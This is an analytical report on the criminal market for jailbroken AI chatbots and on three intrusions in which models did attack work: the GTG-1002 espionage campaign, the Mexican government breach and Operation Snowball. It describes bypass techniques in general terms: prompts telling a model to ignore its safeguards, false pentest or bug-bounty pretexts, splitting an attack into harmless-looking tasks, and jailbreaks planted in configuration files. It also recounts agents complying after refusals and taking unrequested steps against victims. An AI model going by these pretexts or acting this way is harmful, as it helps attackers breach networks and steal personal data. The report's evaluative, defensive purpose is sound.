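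Researchers identified two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. That is about $16,000 a month, which is a good income for one person but small by the standards of organised cybercrime. The researchers report that the amounts fitted the advertised prices. However, 57 of the 84 payments were in Ethereum and averaged only $27, when a month's subscription cost €109, so some of them may not have been full purchases.

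The revenue shows that dozens of people were willing to pay, but not how many of them received a working chatbot. The research team paid and did not receive one.

The seller closed WormGPT within months, citing media pressure, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots still using the name to attract buyers, and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. The operators of one website with a similar name claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new unrestricted model, but the two researchers were suspicious of that figure.

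The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes how Cato Networks examined two of these successors in 2025. Different sellers had advertised them, one on a criminal forum in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both products used existing models. One was a wrapper around Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, with a system prompt telling it to ignore its safeguards. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, with a similar prompt. Sellers of such products typically charged €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation.

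xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could look for the hidden prompt in its traffic and cut off the seller. Mistral AI can't do the same for Mixtral, because anybody can download the model and run it elsewhere. Neither company responded to The Record's requests for comment.

According to KELA, the ransomware group Kill Security accused several sellers of WormGPT of being scammers, warned others not to pay the $200 asking price, and published the prompt for free. KELA presents this as an example of criminals defrauding one another, but Kill Security could have had its own reasons to embarrass rivals.

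### What has changed since 2023

By the end of 2025, new brands had stopped appearing every week, and a few established sellers remained. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no criminal group running a model it had built itself. Their explanation is that training a competitive model is very expensive, and jailbreaking an existing one lets a seller benefit from the billions AI companies have already spent.

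Xanthorox is the best examined of the newer products. Its developer asked for $300 a month in cryptocurrency and claimed to run custom models on private servers, independent of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Sancho and colleagues asked the chatbot for its system prompt, it readily produced one. Much of it was instructions to disregard rules and moral limits. The researchers wondered why a seller with full control over a model would need to jailbreak it.

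The chatbot's output also included a claim that it was running on Gemini. Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, but Google confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that Xanthorox used several commercial AI products and that Google disabled all the accounts it had identified. Such agreement between an outside test and a provider's records is rare in this market.

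Xanthorox did some of what its developer promised. It wrote clear, effective code for running a hidden program in a computer's memory, and a tool for disguising malicious scripts. But it lacked information on fairly recent software flaws, and its internet setting only returned an error message. Sancho and colleagues suspect that the developer limited the product to avoid attracting Google's attention. They did not try the more expensive coding agent, which the developer advertised as able to turn a request for ransomware into a finished program.

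Buyers can also get this kind of product for free. In November 2025, security companies reported on KawaiiGPT, a wrapper that passes requests to commercial models including DeepSeek and Gemini. Someone who pays $300 a month for a wrapper may therefore be paying mainly for convenience, or for privacy that the seller can't guarantee.

#### The market in 2026

ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, from June 2026, covers what criminals said around the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One user of a criminal forum said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. The report gives no prices and mentions no purchase, so the only evidence is that user's word. ZeroFox also saw someone on Telegram claim to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, again without a price. It found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5.

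On 10 June, one day after Fable 5 came out, a Russian-speaking forum user announced a way around its restrictions on security topics. The user posted the complete jailbreak file and a demonstration for free. The post is solid evidence that people start attacking a new model's safeguards right away and share what they find. ZeroFox repeats the user's claim without reporting a test, so its account doesn't establish whether the file worked.

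Stevens says early jailbreak prompts were mostly noisy and unverified, and often didn't work. Some from 2023 still circulate, including one that a forum user has offered free ever since. A buyer who sees a long-lived thread may mistake its age for a sign of quality. Lin and colleagues found something similar among paid services. By March 2024, 24 of their 25 listings were still online, but only four of the nine services they had tested were working. Three of the others had stopped when OpenAI retired the models behind them.

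Stevens also reports that criminal forum users increasingly combine several models, retry failed requests automatically, and look for ways to use AI throughout an attack. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* lists private prompts, uncensored models and API access among what they now seek. A secret prompt should keep working longer than a public one because the provider has fewer chances to see it, but secrecy also makes it harder for a buyer to tell whether the prompt is worth the price.

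Resold access to AI models has quality problems too. The security firm Cyberoo read a discussion on a criminal forum in which users accused resellers of passing off other models as Claude. They said that supposedly different versions gave nearly identical answers, and that trivial questions ran up large bills because of a very long hidden prompt. Users who had tried uncensored models complained of code that called nonexistent functions. These are anonymous complaints about other anonymous people, but they are specific and match what researchers found when they bought products themselves.

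### Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued one group of sellers, which it calls Storm-2139, and accuses its members of selling access to AI models together with a way past the models' safeguards. The law firm Akin's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, dates the original suit to December 2024. The court unsealed it the following month. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

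Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how the service worked. A user typed a description of an image into a simple program. A relay server sent the request to Microsoft with an API key stolen from a customer of Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses. The server then passed the image back, so the user needed neither an account nor programming skill. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says members of the network took credentials that customers had exposed in public sources, though according to the complaint it isn't known exactly how they got every key.

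The program also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting image requests to make them safer, as it normally does. It showed users when a filter had rejected their wording, which, according to Microsoft, helped the network work out how to get around the filters. The developers allegedly sold the service with detailed instructions for making harmful content.

Microsoft's complaint is better evidence of what buyers received than any advert, because Microsoft runs the service that was misused. It says the network produced thousands of harmful images between July and September 2024, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. But the complaint is one side's account in a lawsuit, and some of the allegations may not stand up in court.

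The Storm-2139 case is evidence of a market for jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that criminals buy them for cyberattacks. Users made abusive images, and Microsoft does not accuse them of using an AI model to break into a company or write malware. Three of the seven users in the complaint got access but don't seem to have made anything that broke the rules.

### Why forum mentions don't measure use

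Companies that monitor criminal forums often publish how many times a word appeared. KELA counted 2,747 mentions of jailbreaks for public chatbots in 2023 and 4,167 in 2024, a 52% increase. Mentions of "dark AI" tools such as WormGPT rose 219%, from 1,632 to 5,214. Even after the increase, jailbreaks averaged only about 11 mentions a day across everything KELA monitors.

A mention of a product can be an advert, a question from a curious teenager or a complaint about a scam. A keyword search would count Kill Security's warning against buying WormGPT the same way as a recommendation, because both contain the product's name. Sellers can also raise the total by posting repeatedly. In the study by Lin and colleagues, one person was responsible for 44% of the listings, and removing those listings would have reduced the apparent supply without changing the number of buyers.

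The total also depends on which sources the company monitors. If it monitors 100 Telegram channels one year and 150 the next, and each channel produces 20 mentions a year, the count rises 50%, from 2,000 to 3,000, even though interest in jailbreaks hasn't grown. The share of all collected posts that mention jailbreaks would be a better measure than a raw count, provided the company kept watching the same channels.

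BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, says in *Dark AI* (2026) that before 2025 criminals discussed using AI in attacks only in sporadic posts. KELA, which searched for the names of chatbots and tools, counted thousands of mentions in 2023 and 2024. Both may be accurate, because the companies were looking at different things and BI.ZONE's analysts may also follow different forums.

Usage counters come a little closer to measuring use. On one of the public platforms that Lin and colleagues examined, malicious chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. These figures show that people tried the chatbots, perhaps many times each, but not what they did with the answers. Someone testing whether a chatbot will swear is counted the same way as someone writing malware.

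Mention counts are still useful for spotting a new product or a sudden change of interest, and a sharp rise after a model's release is a good reason to read the posts themselves. But mentions, however many there are, remain level 2 evidence until somebody connects one of the products to an attacker's account or a victim's machine.

### Claims that rest on a security company's word

Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from companies that sell protection against it. KELA, ZeroFox and Bitsight sell information about criminals' activities, and readers can't easily check their counts and forum sightings without access to the same private collections. Trend Micro's article on Xanthorox recommends the company's own product for filtering harmful requests. Cato's identification of Grok and Mixtral rests mainly on its own examination.

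Talos and Sancho and colleagues both reported that a notorious product was fake or disappointing. Their employers would have had more to gain from a frightening result, so these reports are fairly credible. Broad claims about the threat deserve more caution because they can serve that commercial interest. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that criminal AI has moved "from experimentation to industrialization", but the same report describes a market of copied brands and wrappers around other companies' models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said more cautiously that financially motivated criminals had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools.

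The academic study has fewer of these problems. Lin and colleagues published the prompts they collected and the answers they received, so other researchers can repeat parts of the analysis.

### Checking a listing

Four questions are usually enough to tell, without buying anything, whether a jailbreak advert describes a plausible product or gives only a name and a price.

- Does the seller show output? A screenshot is weak evidence, because anyone can edit one or pick the best of many attempts. A recording of a complete session is better, and a test by someone with no connection to the seller is better still. Even then, the output has to do what the advert promises. Code that compiles may only print a description of the flaw it is supposed to attack.
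- Which model answers? If the product runs on a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and close it down. If it runs on an altered open-weight model, there may be no jailbreak involved, and the reader should ask whether the model is any better than a free download. A seller who claims to have built a powerful model alone is almost certainly exaggerating.
- Is the prompt already public? Researchers can compare a recovered prompt with published collections. A match means that the seller adds little except convenience, and that the provider has probably seen the prompt too.
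- Do buyers complain? Complaints about missing deliveries often appear in other threads, as they did with WormGPT, whose own sales page showed no scam reports. Praise is worth less when sellers hand out free copies or reward promotion. An absence of complaints means little for a product that nobody has bought.

The seller of EvilAI claimed to have used the bot to create a program that steals passwords, but KELA does not report testing either the program or the bot. The seller also said that the bot combined GPT-4 with models from Mistral AI and had been trained on malware and phishing pages. OpenAI never released GPT-4's parameters, so the seller could not have been running it privately, and any request that reached GPT-4 would have passed through a provider's systems and any safeguards there. It is unknown whether the bot's prompt was public. Promoters got the bot for free, so their recommendations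 are weak evidence of its quality.

This doesn't prove that EvilAI was a fraud. A $10 wrapper might well have written simple malicious scripts, as Evil-GPT did for the same price in 2023. A test purchase could show whether EvilAI worked.

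## Checking recorded intrusions for a jailbreak

Showing that somebody used a jailbreak against a victim takes records from an attack, because a test purchase can show only that the jailbreak works. The fullest records so far come from three investigations, which cover an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a breach of Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025, and Operation Snowball, an attack on a European telecom provider that became public in November 2026. In all three, the attacker used a pretext or a jailbreak prompt, and a model then worked against real networks. How much an outsider can confirm depends mostly on who found the records.

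### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected this campaign's sustained activity in mid-September 2025 through its own monitoring of Claude. Over the next ten days, it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It calls the attackers GTG-1002 and describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group, but has published no evidence for that attribution.

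The group had built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests.

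Anthropic writes that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part, which implies that it would have refused a plain request. But the company published no prompts or refusals, so a reader can't tell whether Claude refused many times before complying, or never refused because the operators started with the pretext.

After a human entered a target, Claude mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept written notes, which let operators resume after a break or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted.

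#### What "80 to 90 percent" means

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the pattern of use, but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work.

Two examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check of its estimate. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. That fits the estimate fairly well if operators also spent time choosing targets and setting up the software.

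An AI agent can do a large share of the work in an attack without contributing much to its success. For example, an agent might do nearly all the work by trying a thousand passwords, yet the attack fails because none of them are right. The humans also made the most important decisions in their few minutes of work. They approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

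The success rate was low. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the attackers got into about one in six.

Claude's errors hindered the attackers. It listed credentials that didn't work and labelled public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check all its output. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how.

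#### Doubts about the report

Experts were divided over the claim that this was the first attack of its kind, according to a headline accompanying Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Doubt is reasonable because Anthropic is the only source for the prompts, commands, attribution and victims. It named no victim, so nobody else can ask one what happened. It also left out the server addresses and file fingerprints that security companies often publish so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder.

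Admitting that its product broke into government agencies is embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes the admission more believable. But in the same report, Anthropic presents Claude as able to do the work of whole teams of hackers and recommends that security teams adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. The report's broad conclusions therefore deserve more scepticism than the admission. For example, Anthropic suggests that other companies' leading models probably show the same pattern, while acknowledging that it can only see how people use Claude.

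The report gives two pieces of evidence that an AI model was doing the work. At its peak, the activity ran to thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is far too fast for a person typing. Speed alone is weak evidence, since an ordinary scanning program is also faster than a person. Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which is more useful because it suggests that Claude was sifting stolen files and not just giving advice.

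Later cases have also made the campaign more plausible. In Mexico and in Operation Snowball, people outside the AI companies found records of models carrying out long series of commands in real networks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the GTG-1002 way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates. None of this confirms the handful of victims in the 2025 campaign, so the case's rating of level 5, use against a victim, rests only on the provider's account.

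The same limit applies to a data-extortion case that Anthropic published in August 2025. The attacker began with compromised VPNs (encrypted connections that staff use to reach an office network from outside), and humans directed the operation throughout. Anthropic's November report mentions this case only for comparison and doesn't describe what the attacker told Claude or whether Claude refused. Judging by that summary, the case is evidence that a criminal used a model in real intrusions, but it doesn't show whether a jailbreak was necessary.

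### The Mexican government breach

The records of the Mexican breach came from the attacker's side. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible material from recent attacks while testing new ways to watch hackers online. It included long conversations in Spanish with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reported the findings in February, and Gambit released a full technical report in April.

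The first accounts described about a month of activity and 150 gigabytes of stolen data. According to the April report, the attack continued until mid-February. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of that report, counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker over 34 sessions, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands, about five per prompt.

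Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) provides a second firm's reading of files from a server the attacker controlled, so the case doesn't rest on Gambit alone. It dates the start of the intrusions to 27 December 2025 and also describes Claude refusing and later complying. Oasis and Gambit may have read many of the same files, so their agreement is good evidence of what the files contain but weaker evidence that they are genuine.

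Anthropic's response fills much of that gap. The company investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts involved, and told reporters that the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak succeeded. It is rare for outside investigators to recover the conversations and for the provider to then confirm the bypass, especially when confirming it reflects badly on the provider.

#### Refusals before and after the jailbreak

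The attacker pretended the work was for a bug bounty. Claude warned early on that it looked malicious and objected in particular to instructions to delete logs, replying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then stopped arguing and changed approach, and Claude went ahead.

This sequence is the best evidence in any of the three cases that a jailbreak affected the outcome. The attacker tried several times to get the same thing from the same model, and succeeded only after changing the prompt. It still isn't a controlled test, because repeating an earlier prompt might also have worked.

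Accounts differ slightly on how long the bypass took. Live Science reports that the hackers needed 40 minutes to get past Claude's guardrails. SOCRadar says the 40 minutes ran from Claude's first refusal to the moment the attacker could run commands on a live server at the tax authority. If SOCRadar is right, the bypass took less than 40 minutes, because that period also included getting the exploit to work. Such work could go quickly. In the records, Claude makes eight edits to one script in seven minutes.

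Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude still refused or resisted some requests throughout the campaign. It questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write certain tools. Anthropic also said that Claude continued to refuse some requests after the attack was under way. The jailbreak was therefore far from universal. The attacker didn't need it to work on every request, because a refusal can stop an intrusion only if the attacker has no other way to do that step, and this attacker had a second AI model available.

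#### What the two models did

According to SOCRadar, Claude generated about 75% of the commands that the attacker ran remotely on victims' systems. This figure counts commands, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign.

The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to analyze the systems Claude had reached. A custom program collected information such as running programs, settings and credentials from 305 servers inside the tax authority and sent it to GPT-4.1. The model turned this into 2,597 structured reports, and the attacker gave the findings to Claude.

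Gambit told reporters that the attacker also got advice from ChatGPT on moving through networks and on the chance of being caught. OpenAI, however, said it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that break its rules, that its tools had refused, and that it had banned the accounts.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI's models may have refused openly malicious requests while accepting others that looked like routine system administration. Many honest customers ask for summaries of a server's settings. The recovered material is good evidence that the attacker used GPT-4.1, but the published accounts don't describe a jailbreak of it.

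#### Which victims are confirmed

Gambit named eight victims in its February findings, and the April report added the Mexico City health department. In Claims Journal's coverage, none of the named bodies confirmed Gambit's account and two disputed it. The table shows those responses next to SOCRadar's list of what the attacker reportedly took.

| Public body | What Gambit reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
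| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Said it had identified no breach |
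| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bids | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas state | Break-in to the system that manages user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | Break-in to an email server | None reported |

The electoral institute said only that it hadn't identified any unauthorised access, which would also be true if it had missed the intruder. Jalisco denied outright that anyone had breached its systems, but it added that the attack had affected only federal networks, which supports Gambit's claim about federal victims. Mexican officials had also said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, though it isn't clear whether they meant this attack.

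Files on the attacker's server are stronger evidence than either side's statements. Oasis Security found personal records from birth, marriage and death registrations, a report of a successful database break-in, and signs that the attacker had gained full control of at least one machine. It also found data dumps in a folder labelled with the tax authority's initials, and described them as potentially related to a tax administration system. Oasis's list of targets includes Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, but not Jalisco or the electoral institute. The list may be incomplete, but the evidence of a theft from the civil registry is still stronger than the evidence of one from the electoral institute.

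Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so 195 million taxpayer records can't each belong to a different living Mexican. The total probably includes companies, people who have died and duplicates.

Dividing the reported amount of data by the number of records shows whether that many records could fit. If all 150 gigabytes were taxpayer records, each would take up about 770 bytes, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers. If the 150 gigabytes also included the 220 million civil records, the average would fall to about 360 bytes. Short lines of text could fit in that space, especially if compressed, but there would be almost no room for scanned documents.

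Some figures also changed as the story passed between outlets. Live Science quotes Gambit's report as listing "295 civil records", while SOCRadar gives about 220 million for the civil registry alone. SOCRadar separates the 13,800 electoral institute records that the attacker took from tens of millions that the attacker could probably have reached, so a headline that adds the two would wrongly report possible access as theft.

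It is even less certain what the attacker did with the data. SOCRadar describes a tool that drew live information from the tax authority's systems and another that used it to forge tax certificates. Gambit said in February that it wasn't clear what the attacker had done with the stolen identities, if anything.

#### The water utility

The part of the attack that targeted the Monterrey water utility sounds the most alarming, and it has also received the most detailed outside analysis. Gambit asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the material from it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

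The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial side, where computers monitor and control physical equipment. It identified the server as a valuable target, though nobody had asked it to look for such a system. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, made a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically.

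None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. The evidence supports the claim that a hacker used AI to help break into the water company's office network, but not the claim that AI hacked the water supply.

Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Its account of the break-in is more credible because the company instead wrote that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype, and that it doesn't currently see autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real attacks.

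#### After the bans

Banning the accounts doesn't seem to have ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a break-in at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. It traced the attackers' web infrastructure to a server with the same address as the one Oasis had examined. The infrastructure was still active in June, and the attackers had also targeted federal ministries in Mexico and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador.

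The evidence that attackers used AI is weaker in these later attacks. Unit 42 saw the intruder fail repeatedly to copy sensitive files, then try again with a series of numbered, corrected scripts. It also found a chat program on the attackers' server that can connect to many AI models. Unit 42 concluded that the attackers had used AI to write the scripts, which is a reasonable inference, but people also number and correct their own scripts. Unit 42 published no prompts from these intrusions and described no jailbreak, so we know that victims were harmed but not whether a safeguard failed.

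### Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs came across the attacker's unprotected working directory and published its findings on Operation Snowball on 8 November 2026. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its jailbreak prompt was about 78,000 characters, about as long as 13,000 words of English, and part of it was meant to stop the model from refusing.

The human operator wrote very little. Mascellino reports that the messages, translated from Chinese, included "Go on" and "Stop". The operator also chose the range of network addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and asked about flaws the agent had listed. The agent did the rest over more than two weeks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign with even less human input, in which the agent picked a new target after a single instruction.

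The agent got into the telecom provider through a flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks software that Cisco had fixed in August. It took over more machines using two older flaws, catalogued in 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one attack, the agent switched to another method without being told to. When the defences blocked a program it was using to pass traffic through the network, it wrote a replacement.

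The surviving transcripts contain no refusals, but that doesn't show whether the model would have complied without the prompt. The operator may also have tested earlier versions, met refusals and deleted those sessions. In Mexico, investigators could compare Claude's behaviour before and after the bypass, but the Snowball records don't show how the model behaved before the operator used the prompt.

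Somebody with the recovered files could test whether the jailbreak mattered by giving the same version of the model a sample of the agent's tasks in an isolated test network, once with the long prompt and once with a plain instruction. If the model refused most of the tasks only when given the plain instruction, the jailbreak mattered. Mascellino's article mentions no such test. The length of the prompt suggests that its writer expected refusals, but a plain instruction might have worked too.

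The evidence about victims is also uneven. Malbear said the transcripts themselves showed the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and account data belonging to a healthcare organisation. The claim about millions of patient records is weaker because it comes from the agent's own reports. The agent reported reaching them through a database that still used its default password. That route is plausible, but GTG-1002's operators had to check similar claims from Claude.

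Even if the agent reached the records, they may never have left the network. Intruders often gather data in one place before copying it out, and Malbear's post doesn't distinguish between what the agent gathered and what it took away. A careful description is that a jailbroken agent broke into a telecom provider, stole credentials and reported that it had access to patient records. The evidence for the break-in reaches level 5, but it is still unclear how many of the 13 hosted organisations the agent got into.

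### Could the attackers have managed without the jailbreak?

None of these cases proves level 6, harm that the attacker could not otherwise have caused. The methods were mostly familiar. GTG-1002 relied on free security tools, and Snowball's agent exploited flaws already listed in public catalogues. Dragos found that the Monterrey scripts were based on publicly available techniques. Given enough time, a skilled team could have carried out any of these intrusions without AI.

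However, the models clearly saved the attacker time. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time needed to develop attack tools from days or weeks to hours. One program for controlling hacked machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Claude also supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. Dragos saw no sign that this person understood industrial systems, and SOCRadar describes the attacker asking for explanations of unfamiliar technology and then continuing.

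One experienced person could have typed the 5,317 commands run between 27 December and the middle of February, which come to a little over 100 a day. The attacker saved time by knowing which command to run next and by having working scripts within minutes. In Anthropic's espionage case, by contrast, no human team could have sustained the rate of several operations per second.

These comparisons are all between an attacker with AI and one without it, but Level 6 is about what the attacker who targeted Mexico could have done if Claude had kept refusing. The attacker was already using GPT-4.1, and other models were available with weaker safeguards or none. Snowball shows that an agent running on a different company's model could carry out a long intrusion by late 2026, but not that the alternatives were good enough in December 2025, when the attack on Mexico began.

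Researchers could test how much the jailbreak of Claude mattered to the victims by giving the steps it first refused to other models available at the time. The jailbreak made little difference if those models produced working results about as quickly, and a large difference if they failed or needed weeks of correction. None of the published investigations includes such a test.

The table shows which of the six levels of evidence each case reaches. The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach reach the same level, but the evidence for the breach is much stronger because it doesn't all come from one company.

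| Level | Extortion case, August 2025 | GTG-1002 | Mexican government | Operation Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published jailbreak | No link shown | No link shown | No link shown | No link shown |
| 2. Offered for sale | No link shown | No link shown | No link shown | No link shown |
| 3. Attacker tries it | Unclear from Anthropic's later summary | Yes, on Anthropic's word | Yes, from recovered conversations and Anthropic | Yes, from the recovered prompt |
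| 4. Model complies | Claude took part, but any bypass is unclear | Yes, on Anthropic's word | Yes, after refusals, from the same two sources | Yes, from the transcripts |
| 5. Use against a victim | Yes, on Anthropic's word | A handful of about 30 targets, none named | Strong for some bodies, while two others dispute it | Strong for the telecom provider, unclear for the 13 others |
| 6. Harm not otherwise possible | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

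## Tracing an attack back to a published or purchased prompt

Nobody has publicly traced the jailbreak in any of these attacks to a website or a seller. Where a jailbreak came from matters to anyone deciding whether to publish one or whether to shut down sellers. If attackers mostly write their own prompts, neither decision makes much difference to the number of attacks.

### How investigators can establish a link

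The most direct method is to compare a prompt recovered from an attack with public collections, such as the one Shen and colleagues gathered. An exact copy is easy to find. To recognise an edited copy, investigators can look for long runs of identical words and for shared odd phrases and spelling mistakes.

A match with a known jailbreak is better evidence of copying when an attacker working alone would be unlikely to write the same words. Shared wording is therefore much stronger evidence than a shared story. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an investigator initially thinks a prompt is as likely to be copied as original. The prompt claims that the work is an authorised security test, as do 70% of copied jailbreaks and 60% of original ones. That claim raises the chance that the prompt is a copy only from 50% to 54% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6)). Suppose the prompt also contains a long,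 clumsy passage from a public jailbreak, which would appear in 80% of copies but only one in a thousand original prompts. That passage alone would raise the chance from 50% to above 99%.

Investigators also need to know whether the public version appeared before the attack. If it appeared afterward, the attacker may have posted it, or both texts may come from an older source. Finding no match proves little, because collections of prompts miss private messages and deleted posts.

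A jailbreak saved on the attacker's computer shows that the attacker could have used it, but investigators need the session logs to tell whether the text ever reached a model.

Timing can suggest that an attack used a particular prompt, though coincidences are common. A forum user posted a free jailbreak file for Claude Fable 5 the day after the model's release. A burst of misuse that week could have come from readers of the post, or from people who would have attacked the new model anyway.

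Payment and chat records can identify a buyer, but they don't prove that the buyer received a working product. Three sellers took money from Lin and colleagues and sent nothing. To connect a purchase to a victim, investigators would need something like the seller's server logs, showing requests from one customer that match traces on the victim's systems.

A model's provider is in the best position to trace attacks back to these prompts. It could compare public collections with the prompts from all the accounts it has banned for hacking, then publish the share of those prompts that matched without revealing any of them.

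### A jailbreaking module among an attacker's files

In one case, investigators found a public jailbreaking tool on an attacker's machine. The attacker, who spoke Chinese, was running a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that connects a model to tools. The agent accidentally put the contents of a server online, and Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, examined them. The exposed files included the agent's settings, target lists and session logs.

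Hermes Agent can load "skills", packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. The attacker's copy had three for attacking systems, including one for jailbreaking models. Unit 42 describes the other two as custom-made and the jailbreaking skill as "framework-bundled", meaning it came with Hermes Agent. Its presence is therefore weak evidence of what this attacker intended, since other people who installed the program presumably received it too.

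The report's table of settings lists the jailbreaking skill as "available". Unit 42 doesn't report that the attacker ran it, that its text reached DeepSeek, or that DeepSeek refused a request beforehand.

The evidence about software exploits from the same server is much better. Unit 42 traced the exploit code that the agent downloaded to named public repositories, and the session logs record the agent trying to use it. The attacker had also copied public code for a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software. Unit 42 found that this code couldn't work and reported no sign that anyone had changed or run it. Likewise, the evidence about the jailbreaking skill shows only that the attacker had a public jailbreak, so a headline saying that the attacker "used" one would go beyond the evidence.

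The attacker may still have used the skill in a session that Unit 42 didn't recover. The detailed account of the agent's work comes from a single session on 7 May 2026, and the attacker had set OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to limit what it stored on the server. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. That doesn't show whether any of the refused requests included a jailbreak. Unit 42 thinks the attacker settled on DeepSeek because its safety controls were minimal, in which case the skill may have been unnecessary.

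### Jailbreaks in configuration files

A coding agent usually reads a configuration file at the start of each session. Developers use the file to describe a project and set rules for the agent, so the agent gives it more weight than an ordinary document. An attacker who controls the file can change how the agent behaves.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes a ready-made jailbreak of this kind for Claude Code that people were distributing on criminal forums. Screenshots appeared to show that it had produced a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control someone else's computer. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, calls this output "alleged" and mentions no test or victim. The package is evidence that a public jailbreak existed, but the screenshots are about as reliable as those in a seller's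 advert.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a real attack that used the same method, the breach of Mexican government bodies. After Claude refused early requests, the attacker got a long penetration-testing cheat sheet into the configuration file. Later sessions loaded it automatically, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. Once the attacker had full control of a civil registry server, Claude took further steps that nobody had requested but that matched the cheat sheet, which suggests that the file influenced what happened to a victim.

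The digest doesn't establish where the cheat sheet came from. SOCRadar dates the attacker's preparations to November 2025 and says the attacker had prewritten prompts ready before the first intrusion. According to Thomson Reuters, the attacker supplied the cheat sheet three minutes after the prompts that had made Claude suspicious. Few people could write a long technical document in three minutes, so the text probably existed already. The attacker could have written it weeks earlier or copied it from a website, but could also have had another AI model produce it on the spot.

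Even an exact match with a public document might not show that the attacker used a published jailbreak. Penetration testers openly share cheat sheets for legitimate work. If the attacker copied from one of those, the text became part of a jailbreak only because of where the attacker put it.

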